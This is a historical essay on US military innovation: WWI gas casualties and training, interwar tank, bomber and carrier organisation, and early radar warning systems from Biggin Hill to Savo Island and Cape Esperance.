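Gas caused a large share of American casualties but a small share of deaths. Heller counts 224,089 wounded men who reached medical facilities, of whom 70,552, or 31.5 per cent, had gas injuries. Including the 34,249 men who died on the battlefield lowers the gas share to 27.3 per cent. The newspaper report *Poison Gas One of Most Humane Weapons of War* gives the Surgeon General's count of 74,770 gas cases among 274,217 casualties, also 27.3 per cent. Heller's totals omit the Marine brigade, which probably explains part of the difference between the two casualty totals.

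Other published percentages need care. The Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Gas Warfare in World War I* gives gas cases as 31.49 per cent of all casualties, but that is their share of hospital cases only. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online (2014) puts the gassed at 20 per cent of 320,000 casualties, although the 70,552 gas admissions to hospital it reports are 22 per cent of that total.

Of the gassed men, 1,221 died in hospital and an estimated 200 on the battlefield, together about 3 per cent of American battle deaths. The Surgeon General found that 1.87 per cent of gas cases died, against 23.1 per cent of men hit by shells or bullets, and presented this as evidence that gas was humane. The comparison probably understates how deadly gas was, because burial parties often could not tell what had killed a man whose body had been torn apart by shells. Hospital figures, on the other hand, may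 overstate the number of gas cases. Exhausted or frightened men often reported themselves gassed, and when one field hospital reviewed 251 gas cases, it found that only 90 were genuine.

### Poor training or ignored advice

Heller blames the losses mainly on the army going to war unprepared, and some incidents fit that explanation. One night in 1918, a platoon of the 28th Division on its way to the front lay down to rest in shallow shell holes. Rain had weakened the smell, and nobody had told the new troops that mustard gas shells had made the holes. They woke with their backs so badly burned that the skin looked flayed.

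The 1st Division was the only American division to complete the full training course in France, yet its men made the same mistakes as less prepared troops. On 26 February 1918 the Germans fired between 150 and 250 gas bombs at one of its positions. Of the 225 men exposed, 85 became casualties and eight of them died. Heller gives the casualty rate as 33 per cent, but his figures work out to 38. Some men had no time to mask, while others took their masks off too soon or swapped them for a more comfortable French type that gave less protection. In two sectors the division lost more men to gas than to small arms or shellfire.

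That does not prove that training was useless, since the French had warned that the first of these sectors was a very active gas front. A fair comparison between divisions would need to account for how much gas each one faced, which the casualty totals do not measure. Turnover also eroded a division's training. The 1st Division, with a strength of about 28,000, took in more than 30,000 replacements during 223 days in the line. An article in the army's Chemical Warfare Bulletin later argued that well-trained divisions had fought with few casualties while hastily committed ones suffered, but it covered all battle losses, not just those from gas.

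Commanders' decisions caused some losses. In October 1918 about 2,000 gas shells fell around 1,500 men of the 114th Infantry, who were sheltering in ravines, shell holes and woods. Their commander asked to withdraw. The French officer in control of the attack refused because he feared a counterattack, and 500 men became gas casualties. The division's gas officer reported that the men's gas discipline had been good. American commanders also sent troops across gassed ground before it was clear, knowing that Pershing readily dismissed officers who seemed to lack aggression.

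Some of the advice that commanders ignored was impractical. A regimental gas officer in the 2nd Division ordered everyone within 1,200 yards of the front to sleep in gas-proof dugouts, but one battalion commander did not have enough of them. When told that men exposed to mustard gas should take a warm bath, he replied that they did not get enough water to wash regularly. Masks also failed. In the 1st Division, after seventeen or eighteen hours of good gas discipline, sweat loosened the nose clips and carried gas under the elastic.

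The two causes can therefore be separated in individual incidents but not in the totals, because hospital statistics classify men by the weapon that injured them and do not record whether a man unmasked early or a colonel refused to move him. The causes also overlap, since commanders decided how much time to give to gas training, and many preferred close-order drill and marksmanship. Much of the evidence comes from gas officers, who had reason to blame both the troops' ignorance and the commanders' indifference. They may also have softened their later reports. When the 1st Division's commander objected to one gas officer's criticism, the officer's superiors ordered all gas officers not to make such comments.

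Mustard gas caused 39 per cent of American gas casualties. Quick masking was the best protection against a sudden burst of a lung gas such as phosgene, but mustard gas stayed on the ground for days, so a commander's willingness to move his men mattered at least as much as masking. Better drill alone would probably have prevented many of the lung gas casualties but fewer of those from mustard gas.

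### After 1918

Pershing wrote in his final report that gas was so deadly to the unprepared that "we can never afford to neglect the question". Congress made the Chemical Warfare Service a permanent branch in 1920. It remained small but still had its own journal in 1933. That July, the Chemical Warfare Bulletin (1933) welcomed a new chief who had been Fries's executive officer, and credited both men's policies with guiding the Service through "troubled years". The same issue included a cavalry captain's article on mechanised cavalry, part of a series on cavalry and chemicals, so the specialists had kept some contact with the fighting arms.

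The ordinary soldier's skill was harder to preserve. Wartime rules called for at least four hours a week in the mask, and soldiers had little reason to keep that up in peacetime. They also had no later combat experience to learn from, since the First World War was, according to Faith (2015) in *Doughboys and Gas*, the only one in which the US Army used gas as a conventional weapon. By 1984 more than half of the army's chemical forces were in the Army Reserve. Reserve chemical officers had repeatedly asked for a history of how American troops had coped with gas in 1917 and 1918, and Heller wrote his study in response.

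## Tanks, bombers and aircraft carriers between the world wars

Every soldier in 1918 needed a gas mask, but only a few would drive a tank or fly an aeroplane, so armed forces had to decide who should control these weapons. Tanks and aircraft were still slow, fragile and short-ranged, and the officers who controlled them would largely decide their purpose. The United States tried three arrangements. Congress gave the army's tanks to the infantry. The army's airmen ran their own bombers and campaigned for a separate service. The navy put its aircraft carriers under flyers who remained line officers and could rise to command fleets.

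### Tanks under the infantry

In 1918 the US Army had a Tank Corps with its own chief, Brigadier General Samuel Rockenbach. Its French light tanks and British heavy ones managed five or six miles an hour. General Pershing told Congress in 1919 that tanks should remain a supporting arm, and Congress dissolved the corps in the National Defense Act of 1920 and gave its tanks to the infantry.

Officers who had risen through the tank force lost their route to promotion. Dwight Eisenhower had been one of the first in his West Point class to reach lieutenant colonel, and Kingseed writes that the Tank Corps director had repeatedly recommended him. In November 1920 he published an article on the faults of the army's tanks and the qualities a better one should have. According to Morgan, Eisenhower was then warned that he would be court-martialed if he published anything else against "solid Infantry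 doctrine." George Patton, who had led American tanks in France, went back to the cavalry. Rosen's theory of promotion would predict that ambitious lieutenants concluded that working with tanks would not advance their careers.

The infantry did not neglect tanks, however. Woolley (2022), in *Creating the Modern Army*, a history of the army between the wars, finds the infantry's journal full of enthusiastic articles about them. Even the doctrine came from a tank officer, Rockenbach, who wrote in June 1920 that heavy tanks should go ahead to open a path through the enemy's defences while light tanks fought beside the riflemen. The infantry officially adopted this by 1922 and barely changed it for two decades, although several tank officers published arguments for massed formations. In 1937 the chief of infantry was still telling his school to hold tanks back until troops had located definite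 resistance, and to withdraw them once foot soldiers arrived.

No single office controlled tank design. The chief of infantry decided what a tank should do, the Tank School tested how tanks behaved, and the Ordnance Department designed and bought them. In 1922 the War Department limited tanks to fifteen tons because railway cars and bridges could not carry much more, but the Ordnance Department's new medium tank weighed twenty-three. The head of the Tank School protested that nobody could build a useful medium tank within the limit.

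Major General Robert Allen, who became chief of infantry in 1925, preferred a light tank that could be carried on a truck. The Ordnance Department proposed to put the engine in front, so that the same chassis could also serve as a cargo carrier, and twelve civilian car engineers agreed. Captain George Rarey, the Tank School's expert on design, objected. Allen told him that the drawings were no concern of the Tank Board, the panel that tested new vehicles. When the board tried the improved model in 1929, the engine overheated the crew compartment and blocked the driver's view, and the board rejected the tank after about three years of work on it.

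Meanwhile, the board had found a chassis it much preferred, built by J. Walter Christie, a largely self-taught engineer. It ran on rubber-tyred wheels at up to forty miles an hour on roads and used tracks on rough ground. The Ordnance Department resented the rejection of its own tank and refused to buy several of Christie's until it had tested one. By May 1932 the infantry had received four Christie tanks.

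It had little money to buy more. Major General Stephen Fuqua, Allen's successor, asked for 24 tanks, the minimum he needed to begin studying tactics. The War Department refused, so he asked for five. In 1933 the next chief, Edward Croft, complained of "too much talk on, and too little getting of, tanks". Congress paid for 36 in 1934, and the first 18 of a new light model reached the infantry in March 1936. Within two years, fighting in Spain had shown that light tanks could not survive modern anti-tank guns. The new tank had five-eighths of an inch of armour, and the Ordnance Department estimated that protection would take three inches.

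Woolley concludes that lack of money was the main obstacle. Johnson (1998), in *Fast Tanks and Heavy Bombers*, blames the army's culture and bureaucracy, which left the tank under the control of two conservative branches. A favourable Air University Press review of the book even says that the army built what it did because it wanted to. Woolley's explanation is more convincing for the years before 1936, since nobody could run a serious trial with four tanks. But lack of money does not explain the army's ideas about tanks, because officers could have worked out on paper how to use massed tanks, and the infantry rejected the idea at that stage.

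The cavalry was the other conservative branch. In 1928 and 1930 the army assembled a small experimental force that combined tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft, independent of the existing branches. The infantry feared losing its tanks to this force, and the cavalry feared being abolished, especially after President Herbert Hoover suggested in 1929 that armoured cars might replace horsemen. In May 1931 General Douglas MacArthur, the chief of staff, dissolved the force and told both branches to mechanise themselves. The cavalry built a mechanised regiment, later a brigade, at Fort Knox in Kentucky, and called its tanks "combat cars" because the 1920 law reserved tanks for the infantry.

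The Cavalry School spent nearly half its hours on riding and the care of horses, and successive chiefs of cavalry had to modernise the branch while holding it together. Two chiefs managed this by promising a future for both horse and machine. The last chief, Major General John Herr, resisted. *An Army Caught in the Middle* (Johnson, 2018) quotes him as saying, "When better roller skates are made, Cavalry horses will wear them."

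German victories in Poland and France ended the argument. On 10 July 1940 the army formed the Armored Force from the infantry's tank units and the cavalry's brigade, over the objections of both branch chiefs. Only Congress could create a new branch, so the army called the force a service test. That autumn it opened a school at Fort Knox that trained tank crews, mechanics and officers in one place, twenty years after Congress had dissolved the Tank Corps.

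The new force's leaders still thought like cavalrymen. Its first commander, Brigadier General Adna Chaffee, had led the cavalry brigade and put mechanised cavalry officers in key posts to keep out the "plodding infantry tank mentality". They planned deep thrusts against the enemy's supplies and communications, and left German tanks to tank destroyers, lightly armoured vehicles with powerful guns. Army regulations limited tanks to about thirty tons until late in the war so that ships and portable bridges could carry them. As a result, American crews in Shermans faced heavier German tanks. One American army group lost about 4,000 tanks in action between D-Day and the German surrender. Guns, mines and hand-held rockets destroyed many of them, so the figure does not measure losses to German tanks. But General George Marshall, the chief of staff, admitted in 1945 that the German Tigers and Panthers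 had outmatched the Sherman in direct combat.

This is the strongest evidence for Johnson's view, because by then the army had all the money it could spend. It also counts against the idea that a separate corps would have solved the problem in 1920. Britain kept its tank corps throughout the period, and its armoured forces in the North African desert are one of Kuo's cases of an innovation that went wrong.

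### Bombers under the airmen

Under the 1920 act, flyers commanded flying units, whereas tank officers had lost control of theirs. Many flyers also wanted a separate air force, and three official bodies examined the question between 1923 and 1925, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *1926 -- The U.S. Army Air Corps Act*. A committee of the House of Representatives recommended independence after eleven months of hearings. A board appointed by President Calvin Coolidge and led by the banker Dwight Morrow recommended against it after two and a half months. In 1926 Congress sided with Morrow and kept the airmen in the army under a new name, the Air Corps. Their best route to independence was now to show that aircraft could win a war in a way no ground army could.

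Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, which moved to Maxwell Field in Alabama in 1931, supplied the theory behind American strategic bombing. They reasoned that a modern state depends on its industry to fight, and that a few plants, such as power stations and ball-bearing works, supply the rest of that industry. An enemy that lost those plants would have to stop fighting, whatever its army did. Because the plants were small targets, crews would have to fly by day to see them. To survive, the bombers would fly high and fast in close formation, so that their guns covered one another. *Lectures of the Air Corps Tactical School and American Strategic Bombing* sets out this reasoning, which its editors call coherent yet controversial.

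The instructors relied on several untested assumptions. They expected bombers to remain about as fast as fighters, as new ones were in the early 1930s, but fighters then improved faster. They also assumed that defenders would seldom find a high-flying formation in time. That was true without radar, but Britain and Germany both had radar by 1940. The school expected more of formation gunnery than frightened men firing at fast fighters could deliver. The Norden bombsight, according to HistoryNet, needed daylight, good weather and level flight. Clouds often covered Germany, and a bomber flying straight and level was the easiest target for anti-aircraft guns. Crews could make themselves safer by flying higher or swerving, but then they aimed less accurately.

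Few people outside the Air Corps could challenge the school's doctrine. Woolley found that airmen rarely dealt with ground officers and that the ground branches' journals hardly discussed aviation. An infantry general might complain that he wanted aircraft over the battlefield, but he could not judge whether a bomber would reach a factory 300 miles behind it. The War Department never formally approved the doctrine, so it never had to examine it closely.

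One critic was Captain Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school. He argued that observers with telephones could warn fighters in time to intercept bombers, citing a 1933 exercise at Fort Knox as proof. His colleagues had a reason not to listen, since bombers that needed protection would weaken the case for an independent air force. Chennault left the army in 1937. Johnson thinks the ambition for independence shaped the whole programme, including the neglect of support for ground troops. In 1941 air staff officers, several of them former instructors, planned the air war against Germany and told President Franklin Roosevelt that if their offensive succeeded, "a land offensive may not be necessary".

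By then the British had tried daylight bombing. Weapons and Warfare's *14 October 1943* reports that the Royal Air Force (RAF) switched to night bombing in 1940 after heavy losses. American commanders replied that British bombers carried weaker guns and flew in smaller formations, which was true. In October 1942 Ira Eaker, who commanded the American bombers in England, maintained that the B-17 "can cope with the German day fighter, if flown in close formation". Air & Space Forces Magazine also quotes him as expecting no excessive losses anywhere in Germany. His crews had so far flown mainly short missions over occupied Europe, often escorted by British fighters.

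On 17 August 1943, 376 B-17s set out in two forces for an aircraft factory at Regensburg and the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt. Their fighter escorts had to turn back near Eupen, Belgium, about ten miles short of the German border. Sixty bombers, or 16 per cent, did not return. Commanders blamed the weather, which had delayed one force and prevented them from sending about 300 bombers together, a formation they thought could defend itself. They also took comfort from their gunners' claims of German fighters shot down, which were roughly ten times the true number.

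They sent 291 B-17s back to Schweinfurt on 14 October. The Germans again shot down 60, this time 21 per cent of the force, with about 600 men aboard. A bomber crew's tour was 25 missions. If one bomber in five fails to return from each mission, fewer than one crew in 250 will finish a tour. Even at a loss rate of 5 per cent, only about 28 crews in 100 will. Staff officers then reviewed the month's figures and found that unescorted bombers had suffered seven times the losses of escorted ones and two and a half times the damage.

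The Eighth Air Force stopped deep raids into Germany until early 1944, though it still attacked ports within reach of its fighters. *‘Black Thursday’*, an account from Maxwell Air Force Base, the school's old home, treats the halt as an admission that the doctrine of unescorted bombing had failed. In December 1943 the bombers in England began to get escorts of P-51 Mustangs, fighters with enough fuel to accompany them the whole way.

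Pfeffer, writing for the Warfare History Network, argues that the planners reasoned logically from what could be known at the time and were not misled by hubris or attachment to their own ideas. Much of this defense is fair. In 1935 bombers were fast, and engineers doubted that a fighter could carry enough fuel for such distances and still fight. The theory also had some value once the bombers had fighter escorts. McConnell, in *The Impact of Faulty Environmental Doctrine*, concludes that the P-51 made daylight precision bombing of Germany viable. Truxal (2011), in *The Failed Bombing Offensive*, blames much of the failure in 1943 on an Allied plan that never settled which commands or targets came first.

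The defence is stronger for 1935 than for 1943. By October 1942 the planners knew that British daylight bombers had fared badly, as had the German bombers that crossed the Channel in 1940 with too few fighters. Lesher, in *The Evolution of Long-Range Escort Doctrine in World War II*, attributes the planners' persistence to a belief that the B-17 was invincible. A muddled target list also cannot explain why escorted bombers came home so much more often. The school's reasoning was respectable, but no one with different interests had both the knowledge and the standing to make the school retest it as conditions changed.

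### Carriers under line officers who flew

The navy faced the same campaign for a single air force, which would have taken its aircraft away. In 1921 Congress created a Bureau of Aeronautics to design, build and repair naval aircraft. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, the bureau began work on 1 September under Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain who was not a pilot. Moffett wanted naval aviation to be indispensable to the fleet, so he kept its flyers as line officers, which the 1899 merger had made the engineers, and fought for their right to command.

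Naval flying had begun only a decade earlier, so nearly all the pilots were junior, while the admirals who would judge aviation had never flown. Moffett addressed this with a new qualification, the naval aviation observer, for officers who learned the work of an aircraft's crew without having to become pilots. He was the first to complete the course at Pensacola in Florida, and the qualification brought more senior officers into naval aviation.

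A 1921 law reserved command of American naval flying units for flying officers but did not cover carriers. In 1924 Commander Kenneth Whiting, who had been executive officer of the first American carrier, the *Langley*, proposed sending Naval Academy graduates straight to flight training without the usual tour in a surface ship. Most non-aviators outranked the flyers and believed that commanding aviation at sea required seamanship and years afloat. On 24 June 1926 Congress extended the flying-officer requirement to carrier commands, acting on the Morrow board's naval recommendations.

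Accounts differ on what the law required. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article on careers, it reserved command of carriers for aviators. According to the navy chronology reproduced by HistoryCentral, it reserved command of stations, schools and flying units for aviators, but let either aviators or observers command carriers and their tenders. The second version fits later events better. In 1926 hardly any pilot was senior enough to captain a large ship, so a strict rule would have left the new carriers without eligible commanders. The looser rule gave ambitious captains a reason to learn aviation in middle age. Ernest King, later the navy's wartime chief, qualified as a pilot at 48, and William Halsey at 52. Both then commanded carriers.

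The navy also tried to teach all its officers a little about flying. In April 1926 the Secretary of the Navy ordered 25 hours of flight instruction for every new Naval Academy graduate during the first year at sea. By 1929 the bureau was more worried about the cost of trainees who failed at Pensacola, so it turned the introductory courses at two bases into aptitude tests for officers physically fit to be pilots. This gave up some general knowledge of flying among officers in order to get a better group of pilots. Surface officers still worked alongside aircraft, because battleships and cruisers regularly carried scouting planes.

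### Games, exercises and the deck of the *Langley*

The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, was one of two institutions that brought flyers and surface officers together to argue over evidence. Its students fought imaginary battles with model ships under detailed rules. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually a version of the plan for war with Japan. According to the Hoover Institution, the games regularly included aircraft on both sides and taught officers who had specialised in one part of the fleet how the whole fleet fought. Admiral William Sims, the college's president, watched such games in 1921, and by March 1922 he was writing that ["The battleship is dead"](#).

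From 1923 to 1940 the navy also held Fleet Problems, large annual exercises with real ships. Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, describes how the navy treated ideas from the games as hypotheses to test at sea. The college used results from the exercises to improve the figures in its rules. The first four exercises had no carrier, so other ships stood in for one. The *Langley* joined the fifth in March 1925 and, according to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*, provided real carrier operations for the first time.

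Captain Joseph Reeves, who had studied at the War College and then run its tactics department, applied a lesson from its war games to carrier operations. The games suggested that a carrier's strength lay in how many aircraft it could have in the air at once, because the side that struck first with the larger group could wreck the other's flight decks. In 1925, having just qualified as an observer, Reeves took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons and made the *Langley* his flagship. The ship was then operating only about a dozen planes.

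Landing time limited how many planes a carrier could safely send out. After each landing the crew lowered the plane to the hangar before the next could come in, while the others circled and burned fuel. If the planes have 48 minutes of fuel left and the crew needs four minutes for each, it can recover only twelve. If it needs one minute, it can recover 48. Reeves had the crew push each plane to the forward end of the deck instead and leave it there while the next one landed behind it. The crew could then roll the whole group aft, refuel it and launch it together.

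Some of the longest-serving aviators rightly thought this dangerous, because a plane that missed the arresting wires would hit the ones parked ahead. The crew put up a barricade of wires between the landing area and the parked planes, and in June 1926 the Bureau of Aeronautics reported that it had worked. By the late 1920s the *Langley* could operate around forty aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* calls Reeves's changes the basis of all later American carrier flying.

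The episode partly supports each side of the argument about specialists. The man who changed the practice knew less about flying than the pilots who objected, but he knew more about fleets and had the rank to order a trial. The objectors were right about the hazard, which the barricade addressed.

In January 1929 the US Navy's Fleet Problem, a large-scale exercise, was a mock attack on the Panama Canal. The new carrier *Saratoga* left the battleships behind, ran south with a single cruiser and launched about seventy aircraft before dawn. The umpires credited the planes with a successful raid, but also ruled that the defenders had sunk the *Saratoga* three times that day. The exercise gave officers evidence that a carrier could strike alone but was very easy to sink. CIMSEC, a naval affairs forum, reports that results like these gradually overcame the view that aircraft should only protect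 battleships or spot for their guns. According to a StrategyPage review of a history of the Fleet Problems, it also helped that the navy held its critiques immediately, before the participants had moved to new jobs.

How much the college contributed is disputed. A former dive-bomber pilot, writing on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, insists that the fleet, not the college, developed carrier tactics. The *Langley* story suggests that the college raised the question and the fleet answered it. The pilot also finds it mystifying that a navy that had run such exercises was so unprepared at Pearl Harbor. That point is harder to answer, because carrier planes had made surprise attacks on Hawaii in several of the exercises. The navy used the results to improve its own attacks but did much less to improve its defences.

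### Two other navies

In 1918 Britain had more carrier experience than any other country, but it divided that experience between the RAF and the navy. The government created the RAF that April by merging the army's and navy's air services. For two decades the RAF owned the aircraft on British carriers and shared the aircrew with the navy. The cabinet decided in 1937 to return control to the navy, and the change took effect in 1939.

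The transfer of 1918 had moved most of the navy's experienced flyers into the RAF, so few of its admirals in 1939 had worked with aircraft early in their careers. The RAF put its scarce money into bombers and home defence, which left the navy with fewer and less modern aircraft. Until the late 1930s, British carriers also cleared the deck after each landing, which kept their air groups small. The crews were skilled nonetheless. In November 1940, 21 slow Swordfish biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour of Taranto.

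The Imperial Japanese Navy had some officers with aviation experience, although Daniels writes that it failed to develop them and that its hierarchy missed the carrier's value. Yamamoto Isoroku, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had helped run a naval flying school, captained the carrier *Akagi* and headed the navy's aviation department. In April 1941 Japan became the first country to group its big carriers in one fleet, which it could hardly have done without aviation officers.

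The claim fits particular appointments better. Nagumo Chuichi, a torpedo specialist, received command of that carrier fleet largely through seniority. Yet at Midway in June 1942, where Nagumo lost four carriers, neither of the American admirals opposite him, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, was an aviator. The 1926 law applied to carrier captains but not to the admirals above them. Spruance inherited Halsey's experienced air staff, so the Americans may have had more flying knowledge close to the decision-makers, but Daniels makes a broader claim than that.

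Daniels also points out that Japan produced seven carriers in 1942 and 1943 and the United States ninety. Most of the ninety were small escort carriers, and the gap reflects shipbuilding capacity more than the quality of the admirals. Japan's pilot training probably did more damage than its choice of admirals. It trained a small elite before the war and kept the veterans in combat until they died, so it had too few instructors when it needed thousands of new pilots. The United States regularly sent experienced flyers home to teach.

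What Daniels says about Japanese war games is better supported. According to a later account by the airman Fuchida Mitsuo, the umpire in a rehearsal for Midway ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge reduced the number of hits, and one of the sunken ships returned for the next stage of the game. Historians have found other errors by Fuchida, so the details may be wrong. The comparison with the umpires who sank the *Saratoga* three times in a day is still useful, because both navies played war games but differed in whether they let an unwelcome result stand.

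### Contact, command and honest trials

Army airmen gained the command rights that naval aviators also wanted, and gained them earlier, but they did not deal regularly with the officers who would use or suffer from their ideas. Tank officers worked inside the infantry every day but had no senior posts of their own, so a captain like Rarey could be right about an engine and still lose the argument to a general. Naval aviators had both command rights and regular contact with other officers, because a flyer could command a carrier and also had to persuade the surface officers he competed with for promotion.

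The navy could test its ideas more easily than the Air Corps, for a reason unrelated to its organisation. Crews could time landings on an actual deck and discover a wrong guess within the hour, whereas nobody could find out in peacetime how many B-17s would survive over Schweinfurt. The Air Corps could have flown more mock interceptions like the one Chennault cited, but it could not have reproduced attacks by German pilots armed with cannon. This makes the untested doctrine of 1940 easier to excuse, but it also gave commanders a greater duty to watch the first combat figures in 1942 and 1943.

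The cases also differed in funding. The 1926 law that settled carrier command set up a five-year programme to give the navy 1,000 useful aircraft, while the infantry was pleading for five tanks. The navy had a definite opponent in Japan and an ocean to cross, while the army had no agreed enemy until the late 1930s. With three American cases and so many differences, nobody can say how much of the carriers' success came from Moffett's arrangements. Of those arrangements, the observer course would have been the easiest for other services to copy. It cost little and gave officers with the rank to order trials enough knowledge to choose the right ones.

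## Radar: from unread warnings to the combat information center

Unlike a boiler or a tank, a radar set produces only reports that somebody has to interpret. It sends out pulses of radio energy and times the echoes from whatever they strike. An echo gives a good range, a rougher bearing and little indication of what the object is. Early sets showed an echo as a jump in a line on a screen, and an operator had to decide whether the jump came from a bomber, a ship or an island. Somebody else had to compare that judgment with other reports, and a commander had to act on the result within minutes. Britain built an organisation to do this before the war. The United States had radar in Hawaii in 1941 and off Guadalcanal in 1942, but built an adequate organisation only after heavy losses.

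### Biggin Hill and the filter room

By 1936 Robert Watson-Watt's research team had shown that radar could detect approaching aircraft. Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, saw that detection alone would not guide a fighter to a bomber. That July he asked the Air Ministry for trials to find out how long an interception would take if a bomber's approximate position was known when it was ten minutes from the coast.

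The trials began at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent, on 5 August. For the first eight months they used no radar. Controllers worked from positions that were already known or were fixed by radio direction-finding, and radioed courses to the fighters. Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, reports that the officers considered using a machine to calculate the courses but decided at first that a person with practice could judge them better by eye.

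Tizard gave controllers a rule they could apply by eye. The controller imagined a line from the fighter to the bomber, noted the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter at the same angle on the same side. At equal speeds, the two aircraft would meet at the tip of a triangle with two equal sides. If they started 40 miles apart and the angle was 60 degrees, each would fly 40 miles, which took twelve minutes at 200 miles an hour. When the bomber turned, the controller imagined a new line. Every turn and extra minute added to the error, so Tizard wanted interceptions to be as quick as possible.

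Fighters succeeded in 26 of 28 runs against bombers on a straight, agreed course. They did worse when the bombers could turn at will, then improved with practice. By April 1937, in 17 of 20 trials, controllers could bring fighters within three miles of a bomber that changed height, speed and course. A pilot could usually find a bomber three miles away on a clear day but not at night.

Radar reports were less precise than the positions used in the first trials. An operator at a coastal station read the range and bearing, estimated the height and number of aircraft, and telephoned the figures to the filter room, where a plotter put a counter on a map table. A bearing could easily be five degrees out, which misplaced a bomber 60 miles away by about five miles. Ranges were far more accurate, so an officer called a filterer took the ranges from two neighbouring stations, pictured an arc around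 each station, and placed the aircraft where the arcs crossed. The filterer also judged whether two counters represented one raid or two, and whether either might be friendly.

A teller then read the corrected track to the operations rooms. A controller at group headquarters chose which squadrons to send, and a controller at a sector station steered them by radio using the Biggin Hill methods. Each job needed its own short training. Operators, many of them from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, learned to read the screen, and filterers learned to reconcile conflicting reports. Sector controllers were usually experienced flyers, because pilots had to trust the person directing them. The filter room had begun at Bawdsey, the radar research station in Suffolk. In the autumn of 1938 the Royal Air Force moved it to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, where experienced Bawdsey staff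 ran it from 8 November.

Early in 1940 the system still had serious defects. Stations often reported the wrong height for aircraft and miscounted large formations. The main chain missed low-flying aircraft, so the air force was adding a second chain of smaller sets. Radar faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps had to follow raiders by eye and ear once they crossed the coast. Many British aircraft lacked a device to identify them as friendly. On 6 September 1939, British fighters had taken off in response to a false report, and stations plotted them as more raiders. Spitfires then shot down two Hurricanes, killing a pilot.

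By the summer of 1940 the air force had reduced these faults enough for fighters to wait on the ground until a raid approached instead of wearing themselves out on patrol. Controllers learned to add a few thousand feet to a reported height. Campbell quotes a judgment that Fighter Command might not have been ready for the Battle of Britain without the Biggin Hill trials. Campbell, whose father Sholto Douglas was the staff officer who arranged the trials, wants to correct the view that Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding created the system almost alone. The trials still deserve much of the credit, because they gave controllers four years of practice before the battle. Night defence remained weak until 1941, when fighters began to carry their own effective radar.

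### Opana

The US Army had copied the outline of this system in Hawaii by December 1941. Mobile radar sets around Oahu telephoned an information center at Fort Shafter, where plotters marked the reports on a table. The army ran the sets for only a few hours each morning.

On 7 December two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, kept the set at Opana running after their shift ended at seven, because their truck to breakfast was late and Elliott wanted practice. At 7:02 a very large echo appeared about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the center, but its plotters had left for breakfast. The officer on duty was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had worked there only once before. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California, and the echo lay close to their expected route, so he told Lockard not to worry about it. The privates tracked the aircraft most of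 the way to the island. The first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor at about 7:55.

The radar set had worked properly, and its operators had done their job. But no one at the center was responsible for knowing which friendly aircraft were in the air, and the army had not trained Tyler to judge a report. He could still have telephoned a superior. Half an hour's warning would have let crews man their ships' guns and some fighters take off, though nobody can say how much damage that would have prevented.

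### Savo Island

In August 1942 American marines landed on Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands and captured an unfinished airfield. Aircraft based there made it dangerous for Japanese ships to approach by day, so surface ships fought mostly at night, in narrow waters full of islands and reefs. Neither navy had planned for a campaign there (Spence, 2009, *South Pacific Destroyers*), but the Japanese had trained hard for night battle, sometimes in typhoons. Their ships had no radar and relied on carefully selected lookouts with very large binoculars. Mahnken (2011), in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*, counts all but one of the campaign's major engagements as American defeats, despite the American lead in radar.

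The first came on the night of 8 August. Rear Admiral Victor Crutchley, a British officer, had seventeen Allied warships, fifteen of them with radar, to protect the transports. He divided his cruisers among three entrances to the sound and posted two American destroyers, the *Blue* and the *Ralph Talbot*, farther out to give warning. Crutchley and his superior, Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, considered submarines the main danger and expected any attack by surface ships to come the next morning. The two destroyers had detected aircraft more than 20,000 yards away, which probably encouraged the admirals to think the destroyers would detect ships just as easily. That evening Crutchley left in his flagship to confer with Turner. He put the captain of the cruiser *Chicago* in charge but did not tell the other captains.

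Seven Japanese cruisers and a destroyer reached the pickets just before one in the morning. Their lookouts saw the picket *Blue* at 10,900 yards. The *Blue* came within 5,000 yards of the Japanese line, but its crew detected nothing. Severini and Biddle (2026) calculate that a report from the *Blue* would have given the nearest cruisers at least 45 minutes' warning, and a trained crew needed at most six minutes to reach its battle stations. The cruiser *Astoria* picked up a contact on its air-search radar that night, but according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Variation on a Theme*, it was impossible to confirm by eye.

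When the Japanese opened fire, several Allied captains were asleep or unsure which ships were friendly. The *Astoria*'s captain stopped his gunnery officer from firing for fear of hitting an Allied ship. The fear was reasonable, since an American destroyer torpedoed the Australian cruiser *Canberra* by mistake. The Japanese fired 1,020 eight-inch shells and the Allies 107. Four Allied heavy cruisers sank, and the Japanese lost no ships in the battle.

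Severini and Biddle blame the defeat on training, command and the division of the squadron. They also projected how the battle might have gone if the same ships had received orders in advance, stayed together under Crutchley and used their radar to its full potential. In that projection, the Allies sink the entire Japanese force and lose two cruisers. Because it corrects all the mistakes at once, it does not show how much difference better radar operators alone would have made.

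Severini and Biddle's figures also suggest that the pickets' equipment was partly at fault. Both destroyers had the SC radar, whose beam was 30 degrees wide. At 10,000 yards that beam covers a strip more than 5,000 yards across, so an operator could easily lose a ship among the echoes of nearby islands. The newer SG radar had a 5.6-degree beam, which covers less than 1,000 yards at the same distance, and it displayed contacts on a map-like screen that the SC lacked. The only Allied ship with an SG that night was the cruiser *San Juan*, at the entrance farthest from the fighting. The *Blue*'s operators were also tired and had little practice at finding ships.

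### Cape Esperance

Rear Admiral Norman Scott, who had witnessed the defeat, drilled his ships in night fighting for two weeks. On 11 October he took nine ships in a single column to meet a Japanese force off Cape Esperance. The cruisers *Boise* and *Helena* had SG radar, but his flagship, the *San Francisco*, had only an SC, which he ordered the crew to keep switched off.

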